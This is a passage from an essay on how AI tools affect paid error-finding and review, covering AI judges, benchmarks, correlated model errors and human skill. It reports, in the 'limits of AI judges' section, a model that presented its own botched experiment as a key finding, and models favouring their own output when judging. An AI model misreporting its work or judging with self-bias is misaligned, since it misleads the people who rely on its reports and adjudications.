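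An AI reviewer that reads only the finished paper also lacks access to the material behind it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one such system cannot be trusted on its own, and adds a second review that takes that material into account. ERROR asks authors for their data and code for much the same reason.

Measuring how well these tools work is difficult because somebody has to know which papers are wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions. Its labels are the reviewers' soundness scores, audited against the original papers. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can replace a reviewer. But a paid adversary earns money by finding errors that reviewers missed, and a model that reproduced the reviewers' judgments perfectly would find few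 of those.

### The limits of AI judges

AI models do much worse when no program can confirm the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

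With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is uncertain how much better than guessing Fable 5 was. The other models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, and that future models may close the gap. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so general ability is evidently not enough.

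The human researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked to each other. Discussing their judgments and removing low-confidence ones raised this to 68%, and dropping close calls raised it to 77%. A bounty for showing that a research plan is bad would therefore have trouble finding a reliable adjudicator, whether human or AI.

Models can also report their own errors as discoveries. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their jobs at the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A bounty hunter who did this would be filing a false claim, and the sponsor would need to inspect the experiment's set-up to notice.

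A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and were sometimes more biased.

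A reward scheme has a problem if the AI model that decides who gets the reward also wrote the disputed answer, because the judge is then partial to one side. The tool's owner may be partial as well. Someone who uses OpenAI's model to look for false claims by OpenAI depends on the company being checked, which can change the model or close the account.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

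An unbiased judge can still fail if it has the same gaps as the model it checks. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model answers the same questions and also gets 100 wrong, and a person looks into every disagreement.

| | Errors are independent | Models share half of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Disagreements for a person to examine | 180 | 100 |
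| First model's errors that come to light | 90 | 50 |

In the right-hand column, five times as many errors get through. The user has no warning, because the models disagree less often and so appear more reliable. Adding a third model with the same 50 blind spots would not expose any of them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A second opinion from another company's model therefore helps less than one might hope.

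Shared blind spots also affect who gets paid in a reward scheme. If a human expert disputes an answer that both the original model and the AI adjudicator get wrong, she loses the dispute and her deposit even though she is right. After a few such losses she stops checking, and the errors that only a person could have caught remain. An appeal to human judges would protect her if it cost less than the reward.

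Wirecard's official checkers had the same weakness because they all relied on EY, and it took evidence from the banks to expose it. XBOW's browser test is similarly independent because it does not use a language model and so does not share the model's mistakes.

Sponsors can also plant errors to find out what a checker misses, as DARPA did and Truebit does. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can measure what share the checker finds, which ordinary bounties don't allow. The planted errors must not come from the model being tested, or they may be the kind it is good at spotting.

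### Will people still learn to check?

Google's bug bounty payments show no sign so far that AI tools have driven people out of bug hunting. Google rewarded 13% more people in 2025 than in 2024, and the average total per person rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. But these figures predate the much stronger tools of 2026, and many of the people rewarded probably used AI themselves. The average is also a poor measure of how beginners are doing, because it could rise even if first-time finders disappeared.

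The main worry is that AI tools could discourage beginners. Suppose a student finds 20 simple flaws a year at $300 each. The $6,000 is poor pay, but she is learning, which bug hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey valued about as much as the money. If AI tools find 15 of those flaws first, she earns $1,500 and may give up before she is good enough to find the difficult ones. Training has the same free-rider problem as checking. A hunter trained on one company's products can take her skills to another's, so no single sponsor has much reason to keep beginners from giving up.

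Losing these people would do more harm than their number suggests, because Maillart and colleagues found that a programme needs a steady supply of hunters who think differently from one another. Ten thousand copies of one model can work without tiring, but they add little more variety of thought than a single new hunter would.

Using the tools may also weaken the skills of those who remain. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Persistence matters a great deal in this job because most searches find nothing. Still, these were short tests on ordinary tasks, and a professional who uses a tool every day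 seldom has to work without it.

### People directing the tools

Optimists expect that a person with good tools will check far more than either could alone. The careful, unpaid reports that curl received in 2026 are some evidence for this.

An experiment by the evaluation group METR suggests how fast this may improve. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot, and progress on the task was easy to measure by timing the program. The gain could be much smaller for an investigator who has to decide whether a company's explanation is believable.

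When a tool speeds up only part of an investigation, the rest limits the gain. Suppose an investigation takes 100 hours, with 80 spent reading filings and 20 spent interviewing former employees and weighing what they say. A tool that makes the reading ten times as fast cuts the total to 28 hours, so the investigator can examine about three and a half times as many companies. Even if the reading took no time, the investigator could examine only five times as many.

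Sponsors can encourage this division of labour by running the common tools themselves before opening a bounty and rewarding only the flaws that the tools miss. In 2024, a higher top reward at Google drew experienced hunters to the most sensitive systems, which suggests that people would look for the flaws that pay. This approach would also remove the easy prizes on which beginners learn, so sponsors might set aside part of the budget for first-time finders, or pay them to examine the tools' reports.
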